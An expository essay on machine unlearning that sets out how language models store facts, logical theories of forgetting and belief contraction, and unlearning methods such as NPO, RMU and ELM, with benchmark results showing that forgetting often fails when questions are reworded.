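# Can a concept be removed from an AI model when it can be recovered from its description?

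## What it would mean to remove a concept

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Early work responded to European law, which lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. By the time someone asks, the company may already have trained a model on it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have since used the term for removing many other things, including the Harry Potter books, an artist's style, toxic language, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

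A concept is harder to locate in a dataset than a customer record, which is a single entry. It may occur in thousands of texts, in many wordings and languages, and a reader who has never met it may be able to work it out from other things they know. Whether a language model can lose a concept therefore depends on what counts as losing it, and researchers do not agree on that.

### How a language model holds a fact

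A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, toward values that would have predicted better. This procedure does not set aside a place for each fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people and tracked how they learned the facts. The models first learned general statistics, such as how birth dates are distributed. Progress then stalled for a time roughly proportional to the number of people, while the circuits for looking up a person formed. The models learned which dates belonged to which people only after that. The test biographies used sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so a correct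 answer meant that it could recall the fact without the original sentence.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) suggests that a model may store the same fact separately for different question formats. If it stored each fact once, a model that could complete a sentence with a fact should also be able to pick it out of a multiple-choice list. The paper followed 230 facts through the training of a model with 7 billion weights. In 47.9% of cases where the model already had a fact in one format and was competent at another, the fact had not yet appeared in the other format. The paper also found small groups of components in finished models that mattered for one fact in one format. For facts about countries' official languages, switching off such a group cut accuracy on its own format by 29% to 89% and changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats by at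 most 8%.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) reached a similar view by another method in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They traced which layers of a model have to process a name before the model can state a fact about it. Usually several layers were needed, and in about 80% of cases they found a second route to the same answer through a different set of layers. They do not know whether a model uses these spare routes when nobody is interfering with it, but the fact might still be retrievable through one of them after the main route is deleted.

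Some evidence points against scattered storage. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) silenced a single neuron in one model, and the model lost its recall of one entity but not of others. The effect varied across model families. The finding may also be compatible with scattered storage. For most entities, activating the corresponding neuron was enough to make the model recall correct facts, even when the prompt did not mention the entity. This suggests that the neuron works as an address and that the facts themselves are stored further along in the model. Silencing the neuron would then block access to the facts without deleting them.

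### A birthday and an algorithm

Suppose that a training corpus mentions an invented novelist, Ruth Oakmoor, whose birthday is 9 March 1961. This fact is arbitrary, because no other knowledge implies it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes 100,000 invented people in biographies that Zucchet and colleagues adapted. Each birth date is a random draw from 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possibilities, independent of everything else about the person. A model that has lost such a date can only guess, and will be right about once in 67,200 tries. By contrast, the city where a person works in this dataset depends on where the employer has its headquarters. If someone removed every sentence that names the city, a model could still infer it from the employer.

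The other example is the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, which finds every place where a short pattern occurs in a long text. The obvious method compares the pattern with the text letter by letter, starting at each position in turn. On repetitive text, this can take up to about *n* × *m* comparisons for a text of *n* letters and a pattern of *m*. If the pattern is ABABC and the text is ABABABC, the first four letters match, but the fifth is A in the text and C in the pattern. The matched part, ABAB, ends in AB, and the pattern also begins with AB. So the search can slide the pattern two places, count those two letters as already matched, and continue from the fifth letter of the text without going back. A small table, computed from the pattern alone, gives the right slide for each possible mismatch. The total work then grows with *n* + *m*.

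A capable reader who knows the problem and knows that a method this fast exists has a fair chance of finding it. James Morris and Donald Knuth each found it independently before publishing it with Vaughan Pratt in 1977. But nobody would rediscover the name "Knuth-Morris-Pratt", because it is as arbitrary as Oakmoor's birthday.

### Deleting sentences and deleting what they say

The classical definition of unlearning sidesteps the matter of where facts sit. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) set it out in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. Let *D* be the training data. The forget set *F* is the part of *D* that the model should lose, and the retain set is the rest, *D* \ *F*. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is the reference model. An unlearning method starts from the model trained on *D* and succeeds to the extent that

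Unlearn(Train(*D*), *F*) ≈ Train(*D* \ *F*).

The sign ≈ compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give slightly different weights. Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much, so most methods adjust the existing weights to approximate the reference.

This is a definition about documents, and a model can meet it without losing any knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues explain why with a measure called the memorization score. For a training example *x*,

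mem(*x*) = Pr[correct on *x*, trained on *D*] − Pr[correct on *x*, trained on *D* without *x*].

If only one page gives Oakmoor's birthday, that page has a score near 1, and removing it from the training data removes the date from what the model learns. A textbook page on Knuth-Morris-Pratt probably has a score near zero, because hundreds of other pages explain the same algorithm. When every example in the forget set scores that low, the correct way to unlearn the set in the classical sense is to leave the model unchanged.

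To delete what a sentence says, one has to deal with everything else that says it. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, count two sentences as paraphrases if each implies the other, given the background knowledge *B* that language users share. With ⊨ for "implies", the paraphrase closure of a piece of knowledge *T* is

P(*T*) = { *s* : *B* ∪ {*s*} ⊨ *T* and *B* ∪ {*T*} ⊨ *s* }.

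The set includes translations, because the test concerns meaning and ignores wording. Its boundary is unclear, because whether two sentences imply each other can depend on the background knowledge *B*. Suppose *B* includes only the fact that painters' paintings are among their works. Then "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" implies "the Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci", but the reverse fails, since a work might be a symphony. If *B* also includes the fact that the Mona Lisa is a painting, each sentence implies the other. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis concede that it can be unclear what belongs in *B*.

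Paraphrases are still only part of the job, because other statements may yield *T* in combination. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, uses the term forget-closure for the whole collection: direct statements of a result, rewordings, the intermediate results that lead to it, and longer chains of reasoning that end there. Yang wanted it for a proposed test of whether models can rediscover science, with Knuth-Morris-Pratt as one of the cases. In set notation, counting a single sentence as a set of one,

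C(*T*) = P(*T*) ∪ { *S* : *B* ∪ *S* ⊨ *T*, and no smaller part of *S* is enough }.

For Oakmoor's birthday, C(*T*) might include a pair of sentences such as "Oakmoor turned forty on the day the bridge opened" and "the bridge opened on 9 March 2001". A patient editor with access to the corpus could hope to find all of these. The closure of Knuth-Morris-Pratt includes lecture notes, working code in every programming language, and any set of elementary facts about strings from which the method follows. If *B* implies *T* by itself, the empty set belongs to C(*T*), and deleting more sentences will not help unless the deletions remove part of *B*.

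### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Two position papers from 2026 disagree about which of these jobs should be called "machine unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for the classical definition, which requires a listed forget set and a reference model. Much of what is called unlearning in work on language models, they argue, instead lowers the probability of certain answers, scrambles the model's internal activity on certain topics, overwrites one fact with another, trains the model to refuse, or filters its output. They think these methods can be useful, but that someone has to set a policy defining success. For example, if the target is "Paris is the capital of France", the training data cannot determine whether the model should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. They also blame the loose use of the term for bad measurement. A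 model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on a test that only counts missing answers, even if the reference model would have answered some of the questions.

Triantafillou and colleagues draw a similar distinction but use "unlearning" for the opposite case. They call removing the influence of listed examples "untraining". Since learning means generalizing beyond the examples one has seen, they argue, unlearning should mean removing a whole concept when one can supply only some examples of it. The target becomes Train(*D* \ *F*\*), where *F*\* contains every example of the concept in *D*. They point to experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete list of corrupted examples failed badly when researchers had found only some of them.

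Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Yoon and colleagues call qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" a reasonable compromise, provided that each comes with its own guarantee. The two proposals coincide for Oakmoor's birthday if *F* lists every passage that reveals the date. Neither definition resolves a difficulty with the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm. Triantafillou and colleagues equate a model that never trained on any instance of a concept with one that never learned it, which seems right for a birthday. But a strong enough model trained on *D* \ *F*\* might work out the algorithm when given the problem it solves. An unlearning method that matched this model exactly would be a complete success by definition, even though the resulting model could still produce the algorithm when asked. Triantafillou and colleagues do exclude very general abilities,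 which arise from many different examples, and reasoning about strings is probably one of them.

### Suppression, removal and rederivation

In 2007 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the same problem about human minds. He suggested that people ask how they would regenerate a belief if they lost it. He meant this as a test of understanding, since someone who has only heard from a physicist that light is waves could recover the sentence only by asking again. The answer depends on how much is deleted. Yudkowsky thought that if he lost every proof of the Pythagorean theorem, he could prove it again. If he lost the theorem as well, he was less sure that he would notice there was anything to prove. But he expected to recover it if he were given a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and told that the length of the third side could be calculated.

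A commenter later pointed out that the test stops working for knowledge a person can reason out. A person can work out that the heavier of two objects moving at the same speed has more kinetic energy, but nobody could work out the commenter's given name without learning it from somewhere. Another reader had once rebuilt the quadratic formula from basic algebra, and said there was no way to tell how much faint memories had helped.

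Knowledge is suppressed when a model stops showing it but the weights still hold it, and removed when the weights no longer hold it. A model rederives removed knowledge when it works it out again from what remains. An unlearned model that doesn't answer a question may therefore have had the knowledge either suppressed or removed, and a correct answer may come from knowledge left in the weights or from rederivation.

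There is good evidence that suppression is common. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied several unlearning methods to a model with 6 billion weights. One method cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings, and one round of retraining on the forget set brought it back to about 77%. That recovery alone overstates the evidence for suppression, because retraining on the forget set also teaches the material again. A better test would compare it with how fast a model that had never seen the material learns it. But Xu and colleagues also saw slower recovery after retraining on unrelated text, which is hard to explain if the knowledge had been removed. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed work up to the middle of 2026, mostly on methods that adjust weights by gradient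 steps, and found no family of methods that produced the equivalent of a reference model.

Tests of a supposedly deleted concept should establish whether the model still stores it, whether the model can rebuild it from what is left, and how much reasoning, retraining or hinting from the user that would take. For Oakmoor's birthday, storage is nearly all that matters, since a model that holds neither the date nor any clue to it can only guess. For Knuth-Morris-Pratt, proof that the weights no longer hold the algorithm would matter much less than what the model needs to rebuild it: a full specification, a hint that a faster method exists, or only the problem.

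## What formal logic says about forgetting a defined term

Logicians have studied a simpler version of this problem in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that stores knowledge as sentences in a formal language and derives further sentences by fixed rules. In this version, a reasoner can recover only what it can prove from the stored sentences.

In *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, Eiter and Kern-Isberner warn against confusing two kinds of request. Someone who keeps a database about food and drink might want to drop everything about white wine, or only the claim that white wine goes well with fish. Researchers in this field usually use "forgetting" to mean the first, which removes a term from the vocabulary. They call the second "contraction", since it gives up a belief but leaves the vocabulary unchanged.

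### Forgetting a word

Most later work on forgetting starts from a definition that Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter gave in 1994. Delgrande (2017), in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, offers a simpler version that applies to almost any logic. A theory is a set of sentences, and its consequences are all the sentences that follow from it, whether or not anyone has written them down. To forget a symbol *C* is to keep exactly the consequences that do not mention *C*:

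Forget(*T*, *C*) = { *s* : *T* ⊨ *s* and *s* does not mention *C* }.

Here *T* stands for a whole theory and no longer for a single piece of knowledge.

In 1854, George Boole found a way to compute the result of forgetting a plain true-or-false statement. One writes the theory twice, once with the unwanted statement taken as true and once as false, and joins the two versions with "or". Suppose the theory consists of "if there is fish, there is white wine" and "if there is white wine, there is an ice bucket", and the statement to forget is "there is white wine". If it is true, the first sentence holds automatically and the second reduces to "there is an ice bucket". If it is false, the second sentence holds automatically and the first reduces to "there is no fish". Joining the two versions gives "there is an ice bucket or there is no fish", which means the same as "if there is fish, there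 is an ice bucket".

Deleting every sentence that mentions white wine would have left nothing. Forgetting keeps the link between fish and ice buckets because that link already followed from the theory and does not mention wine. Lin and Reiter proved that, in general, a sentence without the forgotten symbol follows from the theory after forgetting if and only if it followed before. Forgetting therefore preserves everything the theory implies that the remaining vocabulary can express, so it cannot remove knowledge that someone can restate without the forgotten term.

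### Why a definition brings everything back

Let *T*(*C*) be a finite theory that uses the term *C*, and suppose that it implies

∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ↔ φ(*x*)),

which reads "a thing is *C* exactly when φ holds of it". The formula φ does not mention *C*, so this sentence is a definition of *C* in other terms. Let *T*(φ) be the same theory with φ written in place of *C* throughout. Then two things are true:

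Forget(*T*(*C*), *C*) is equivalent to *T*(φ), and

*T*(φ) together with the definition is equivalent to *T*(*C*).

Whenever *C* and φ apply to the same things, replacing one with the other never changes whether a sentence is true, so *T*(*C*) and *T*(φ) are either both true or both false. Since *T*(*C*) implies the definition, it is equivalent to *T*(φ) plus the definition, which proves the claim about restoring the theory. *T*(φ) is therefore a consequence of *T*(*C*), and forgetting *C* preserves it because it does not mention *C*.

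Forgetting *C* keeps nothing stronger than *T*(φ). Take any consequence *s* of *T*(*C*) that does not mention *C*, and any situation in which *T*(φ) is true. Now change the meaning of *C* so that it applies to exactly the things that satisfy φ. *T*(φ) is still true, because it does not mention *C*, and the definition is now true too. So *T*(*C*) is true, and so is *s*. But *s* does not mention *C*, so it was already true before the change. Therefore *T*(φ) implies *s*.

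As an example, take a theory with three sentences:

- A person is a bachelor exactly when he is an unmarried man.
- Every bachelor pays the poll tax.
- Tom is a bachelor.

Forgetting "bachelor" turns the definition into the triviality that a person is an unmarried man exactly when he is an unmarried man. The other sentences become "every unmarried man pays the poll tax" and "Tom is an unmarried man", which still imply that Tom pays the tax. The theory loses only the name "bachelor", and adding the definition back restores "Tom is a bachelor" and every other sentence about bachelors.

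This result depends on the fact that forgetting rewrites the sentences about bachelors in other words. An editor who deleted all three sentences instead would lose the tax rule and Tom's marital status, and the definition alone would not restore them. Nobody does this rewriting in a language model, so whether a model that loses a name also loses what it learned under that name depends on how it stored the knowledge.

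### Beth's theorem

A theory can also settle what a term applies to without containing a definition of it. Suppose a theory contains three separate sentences: all bachelors are men, no bachelor is married, and every unmarried man is a bachelor. None of them is a definition, but together they determine who is a bachelor, given who is a man and who is married. Logicians say that a theory defines *C* implicitly if *C* applies to the same objects in any two situations where the theory is true, the objects are the same, and all other terms have the same meanings.

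In 1953 the logician Evert Beth proved that any term that can be defined implicitly in first-order logic can also be defined explicitly. (First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", where "all" and "some" range over individual things.) If a theory *T*(*C*) implicitly defines *C*, then some formula φ that does not contain *C* satisfies *T*(*C*) ⊨ ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ↔ φ(*x*)).

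One proof uses William Craig's 1957 theorem that when one sentence implies another, there is a third sentence that follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only vocabulary the two share. The proof takes the theory *T*(*C*) and a copy, *T*(*C*′), in which a new term *C*′ replaces *C*. If the theory fixes *C* implicitly, then *T*(*C*) and *T*(*C*′) together imply that *C* and *C*′ apply to the same things. So for any object *a*, "*T*(*C*) and *C*(*a*)" implies "if *T*(*C*′), then *C*′(*a*)". Craig's theorem gives a sentence φ(*a*) that follows from the first of these, implies the second, and mentions neither *C* nor *C*′. Given *T*(*C*), everything that is *C* therefore satisfies φ, and since *C*′ is only a copy of *C*, everything that satisfies φ is also *C*.

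Beth's theorem shows that if the remaining knowledge determines a concept, the concept can be explicitly defined in the remaining terms. The theorem does not guarantee that the definition φ is short or easy to find.

A description defines a term only if nothing else fits it. "A method that finds every occurrence of a pattern in time proportional to *n* + *m*" does not define the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, because other algorithms fit it too. A definition would have to describe the algorithm's table and how the search uses it. That description may still be enough for someone who only wants a fast search, since they may not care which of these algorithms they get.

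### What goes missing when a term has no definition

If *C* has no definition in the theory, then by Beth's theorem there are two situations that agree on everything else and disagree about *C*, so forgetting *C* loses information.

When a theory gives only half a definition of a term, forgetting the term can lose arbitrary facts about what it applies to. *Dual Forgetting Operators in the Context of Weakest Sufficient and Strongest Necessary Conditions* (Doherty and Szałas, 2023) computes forgetting with a lemma that Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1935. The lemma covers theories that imply that every *C* satisfies φ, but not the converse, provided that *C* appears elsewhere without negation. Forgetting *C* still amounts to writing φ in its place. For example, suppose a theory says "every member of the chess club is an unmarried man" and "Tom is a member of the chess club". Forgetting the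 club's membership leaves "Tom is an unmarried man". Adding the rule about members back does not restore Tom's membership, since he might be an unmarried man who never joined.

Forgetting a person's name works similarly. Delgrande shows that it means replacing the name with "someone" throughout. Suppose a theory includes the facts that Ruth Oakmoor was born on 9 March 1961 and that she wrote the novel *The Salt Road*. Forgetting her name leaves "someone born on 9 March 1961 wrote *The Salt Road*". If the theory also implies that the novel has only one author, then "the author of *The Salt Road*" defines Oakmoor, and a reader who learns that she wrote it can recover her date of birth. If the novel might have a co-author, the reader can't tell whether the date is hers or the co-author's.

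First-order logic cannot always state exactly what is left after forgetting. *Forgetting Revisited* (Zhang and Zhou, 2010) gives an example that works like a dance in which each leader is paired with exactly one follower, and each follower with exactly one leader. Forgetting who dances with whom should leave the fact that there are equally many leaders and followers. First-order logic can only approximate this with an infinite list of sentences: for every finite number n, if there are at least n leaders, there are at least n followers, and vice versa. A dance with infinitely many leaders and a larger infinity of followers would also satisfy the whole list. Lin and Reiter's original definition requires the exact result, so it has no first-order answer here, while the version that keeps consequences always has one. Zhang and Zhou prove that the two versions agree whenever the original has an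 answer, so the bachelor result holds under both.

### Giving up a belief

Forgetting Oakmoor's name leaves the date in the theory as the birthday of "someone". To keep her name but remove the fact that the date is her birthday, we have to drop a sentence from the theory.

Delgrande shows that we cannot forget a sentence by treating it as a word and keeping only the consequences that do not contain it. If we remove "John is a student" this way, the theory still contains "there is someone who is identical to John and is a student", which implies the removed sentence. This is the problem of the paraphrase closure again. Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021), in *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*, tried to apply the rules for forgetting words to sentences, and found that only trivial operations satisfied them.

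Forgetting the words in the sentence would remove more than the sentence itself. Delgrande imagines a database containing the statement that hummingbirds reach British Columbia when the salmonberry bushes flower. If climate change makes this false, forgetting "hummingbird" would remove the error, but also everything about the birds' size and colouring.

The standard theory of giving up beliefs comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is known by their initials, AGM. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set *K* that contains all its own logical consequences. Contracting *K* by a sentence *p* gives a smaller set, *K* ÷ *p*, which does not imply *p*. To find it, one takes the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply *p*, selects the best of them, and keeps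 the sentences they all share.

AGM contraction also obeys the recovery postulate, which is meant to keep losses small:

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*.

The plus sign means adding *p* and everything that then follows. According to the postulate, a person who gives up *p* and later accepts it again gets back every belief lost with it. This works because contraction keeps the conditional "if *p*, then *q*" for every *q* that was in *K*. The conditional was in *K* because *q* was, and keeping it never helps to prove *p*, so each of the largest subsets contains it. When *p* comes back, *q* therefore comes back too.

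This seems right for someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it. It seems wrong in another of the Encyclopedia's examples. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells him that the book is a novel, so he stops believing that she had a child. Later a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. By the recovery postulate, he must again believe that she had a son and a daughter, although his only evidence for either was the novel. In a similar case, someone stops believing that George is a criminal, and therefore also stops believing that he is a mass murderer. If they then learn that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, they must again believe that he is a mass murderer.

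Dropping the recovery postulate while keeping the rest of the framework has proved difficult. One alternative, severe withdrawal, avoids the postulate but ties unrelated beliefs together. Someone who believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under severe withdrawal, giving up at least one of them means losing the other too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a plausible contraction for closed sets that does without recovery is still an open problem.

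### Cutting every derivation

The problem comes from treating every consequence of a belief as an independent belief. The reader of the novel believed "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" only because it followed from her having had a son. Many researchers therefore work with belief bases, which list only the sentences that a person holds independently. If the base contains just "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", each sentence implies that she had a child, so the reader must drop both to stop believing that she did. If he later learns that she had a child after all, nothing left in the base restores either belief.

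In 1994 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described kernel contraction, a general method for giving up a sentence *p* in a belief base. A kernel for *p* is a set of sentences from the base that together imply *p*, but no longer would if any one of them were removed. To give up *p*, one must remove at least one sentence from every kernel, because any kernel left intact still implies *p*. The kernels are the parts of *p*'s forget-closure that occur in the base.

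Take Oakmoor's birthday again, and suppose that a base contains these three sentences:

- Ruth Oakmoor's date of birth is 9 March 1961.
- Oakmoor turned forty on the day the bridge opened.
- The bridge opened on 9 March 2001.

An editor wants to remove Oakmoor's date of birth. One kernel contains only the sentence that states it, and the other contains the two sentences about the bridge. So the editor has to delete the direct statement and one of the bridge sentences, although neither bridge sentence implies the date of birth on its own. Deleting the date of the opening also removes the answer to an unrelated question, such as whether the bridge was open in the summer of 2001, while deleting the remark about Oakmoor's fortieth birthday removes an anecdote.

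Hansson's method allows either choice. To decide such cases in the AGM framework, Gärdenfors had suggested ranking beliefs by how useful they are in further inquiry and giving up the least useful first. This should usually mean keeping general laws over single facts, so here we would probably give up the anecdote.

The choice is harder in larger bases. If a conclusion rests on a chain of ten steps, and either of two sentences can support each step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kernels. Deleting both sentences that support any one step would break all of them. But in general, finding the smallest set of deletions that breaks every kernel is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

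The Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm is much harder to remove than the birthday. Under Gärdenfors's ranking, the elementary facts behind the algorithm would be among the last to be given up. And if the logic includes ordinary mathematics, every closed set contains the statement that the algorithm finds every match. AGM contraction exempts such statements from removal.

### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

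Becker and colleagues note that some of this carries over to machine learning, since a trained system might still infer what someone has deleted from its data. But the theorems are about a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion, which is an idealization even for people. The philosopher Isaac Levi read a closed belief set as what a person is committed to believing, which goes far beyond what they actually believe. A language model's knowledge is also far from closed. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model may be able to give a fact in one question format and not in another. Models also make guesses that no proof would support, for instance that a novelist called Ruth is a woman. So a model may be able to recover less or more than what follows logically from its remaining knowledge.

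Contradictions also affect belief sets and models differently. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so two conflicting dates for the same event would put every sentence into the belief set. Training text contains many such conflicts, but models trained on it do not assert everything.

Delgrande also applies his definition to a weaker logic, first-degree entailment, in which contradictions do not have this effect. The sentences from the earlier example can be read as "there is no fish or there is white wine" and "there is no white wine or there is an ice bucket". In this logic, those two sentences do not combine, so the link between fish and ice buckets is lost when someone forgets white wine. How much survives when a term is forgotten therefore depends on what the reasoner can infer.

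Recovering a concept also takes reasoning steps, which the theorems don't count. Taşkesen (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, models a learner as a set of starting concepts and rules for what each combination of concepts makes accessible. In one example, counting gives access to addition, addition to spatial arrays, and addition and arrays together to multiplication. A learner who has the first three is one step from multiplication. Deleting addition and arrays, but not counting or the rules, leaves multiplication reachable but three steps away. Taşkesen proves that teaching toward a known target can succeed if and only if it includes at least the required number of steps.

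Taşkesen's result is about abstract learners and does not come from experiments on language models. It suggests how a deletion could be useful even when the remaining knowledge still implies what was deleted. The model might run out of reasoning steps, or make a mistake in one of them, before deducing the deleted information. Researchers can study how often this happens by removing a fact and testing whether the model deduces it again.

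## How unlearning methods work, and what happens when the question is reworded

Before anyone can test whether a model deduces a removed fact again, they have to remove it. Most methods take a finished model, a forget set *F* and a retain set *R*, and change the weights in small steps that reduce a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the desired behaviour. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general form as

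loss = (average forget loss over *F*) + λ × (average retain loss over *R*),

where λ sets how much the retain set counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. All of them compute it from the particular texts in *F*, which are at best a small sample of the paraphrase closure.

### Making an answer less likely

Suppose that *F* contains the question "When was Ruth Oakmoor born?" with the answer "9 March 1961". Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to an answer after its question. Ordinary training reduces −log *p*, which makes the answer more likely. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses the sign for the forget set. Researchers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set and call the combination gradient difference:

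forget loss = log *p*, retain loss = −log *p*.

But log *p* has no lower limit. Cutting a probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, so training keeps lowering the probability of answers that the model has already stopped giving. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tried gradient ascent without a retain term on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on TOFU (train it a little further after its main training, or pretraining), then try to make it forget some of the authors. Under gradient ascent, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its output turned into gibberish.

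Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) instead. With *p*₀ for the probability that the original model gave to the answer,

forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)ᵝ),

where β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Each step pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with a strength of 2*p*ᵝ/(*p*ᵝ + *p*₀ᵝ). If β is 1, the strength is 1 at the start, when *p* equals *p*₀, and 0.18 once *p* has fallen to a tenth of *p*₀. With a retain term added, NPO gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the TOFU data. Earlier methods had struggled with a tenth.

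Fan and colleagues object that *p*₀ is a poor yardstick, because the original model knows some answers much better than others. Their simplified version, SimNPO, drops it. In its basic form,

forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + *q*ᵝ),

where *q* is the average probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). More exactly, *q* is the *n*th root of *p* for an answer of *n* tokens. Suppose that *q* is 90% for one answer and 1% for another of the same length. At first, NPO pushes equally hard against both, although the model hardly ever gives the second. SimNPO with β = 1 pushes about 48 times as hard against the first.

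These losses depend only on the listed answers to the listed questions. They have no term for "Oakmoor came into the world on the ninth of March 1961", or for the two sentences about the bridge that together imply the date. Other wordings become less likely only to the extent that the model uses the same weights for them. The retain term can even counteract the unlearning if *R* happens to include the anecdote about Oakmoor's fortieth birthday, because training then keeps that anecdote likely.

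### Disturbing the model's activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next as it processes a text. Let *h* be the activation at a chosen layer, and *h*₀ the original model's activation for the same text. RMU picks a random direction *u* and a size *c* in advance and uses

forget loss = ‖*h* − *cu*‖², retain loss = ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²,

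where ‖·‖² is the squared distance. On forget texts, the layer therefore learns to pass on the same meaningless signal every time, while on retain texts it should work as before.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond forgetting* why *u* has to stay fixed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. Picking a new direction at every step would therefore pull the activations one way and then another, leaving them close to where they started.

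Dang and colleagues also tested a variant that adds a direction to the original activation. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. Guessing scores 25%. Adding a random direction cut one model's score from 54.4% to 25.6%. Adding a direction linked to truthful statements instead cut it to 28.2% and raised the model's score on a truthfulness test from 55.0% to 62.3%. They propose that either direction floods the model's internal signal and obscures its access to the knowledge. If that is right, the method can lower WMDP scores without deleting any knowledge.

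### Using the model's own judgment

Pushing a probability down leaves open what the model should write instead. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, take the answer from the model itself. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), runs the original model on each forget text three times: once as it stands, once after a prefix saying that an expert on the unwanted subject wrote it, and once after a prefix saying that a novice did. For each word *w* that could come next, the target probability is proportional to

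*P*(*w*) × (*P*(*w* | novice) / *P*(*w* | expert))^η,

where η sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, the fraction measures how strongly the word suggests to the model that the writer is a novice.

Suppose only two words are possible, a technical term and a vague one, and the original model gives each a probability of 50%. After the expert prefix it gives the technical term 60%, and after the novice prefix 10%. With η = 1, the target probabilities are proportional to 0.5 × 0.1/0.6 = 0.083 for the technical term and 0.5 × 0.9/0.4 = 1.125 for the vague one. Normalizing these values gives the technical term a target probability of about 7%, down from 50%.

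Training then moves the new model's predictions toward these targets on forget texts and toward the original model's predictions on retain texts. Small models need a third loss term to stay fluent on the erased subject. On the biology part of WMDP, ELM lowered the score of Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, from 71.2% to 33.3%, while RMU lowered it to 49.4%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the model's score fell from 62.1% to 57.2% with ELM and to 40.1% with RMU.

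ELM's training signal carries more information than NPO's because it covers every word that might come next, not just the one in the text. But it covers only positions in the forget texts, which for biology were 5,000 passages of at most 700 characters. It also depends on a difference between what an expert and a novice would write. If a novice would write a sentence as readily as an expert, ELM doesn't train the model to make it less likely, even if the unwanted knowledge follows from it and a few other harmless sentences.

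### Asking in another format

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured how well forgetting carries over to questions worded differently from the training texts. They tried to make models forget 200 famous people learned about in pretraining. For Stephen King, for example, they applied gradient ascent or NPO to ordinary prose about him, or trained the model to refuse questions about him.

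They then tested four formats: a direct question, a sentence with a gap, the gap sentence with four lettered options, and a direct question whose answer the model had to spell out character by character. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for a version of Llama-3-8B.

| | Direct question | Gap in a sentence | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
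| Original model | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 42.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 36.3 |
| NPO | 24.5 | 36.1 | 57.5 | 35.1 |
| Training to refuse | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 | 34.3 |
| Redirecting the name | 13.1 | 31.3 | 54.0 | 30.3 |

Training to refuse cut the probability by 58% on direct questions, which most resembled its training examples, but by only 6% on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues call this form-dependent bias. Gradient ascent and NPO worked about equally well on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions. They did much worse when the answer was a letter or a string of separate characters, probably because training had never made those tokens less likely.

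On the multiple-choice questions, a model that had forgotten everything would still give the correct letter about 25% of the time by guessing. Measured against that baseline, gradient ascent took the model only about 31% of the way from its original score to guessing, and training it to refuse took it about 9%. Some of the forgetting is also general damage to the model. On another model, Mistral-7B, NPO cut the probability of correct spelled-out answers by 80% for people it was trained to forget and by 72% for people it was supposed to remember.

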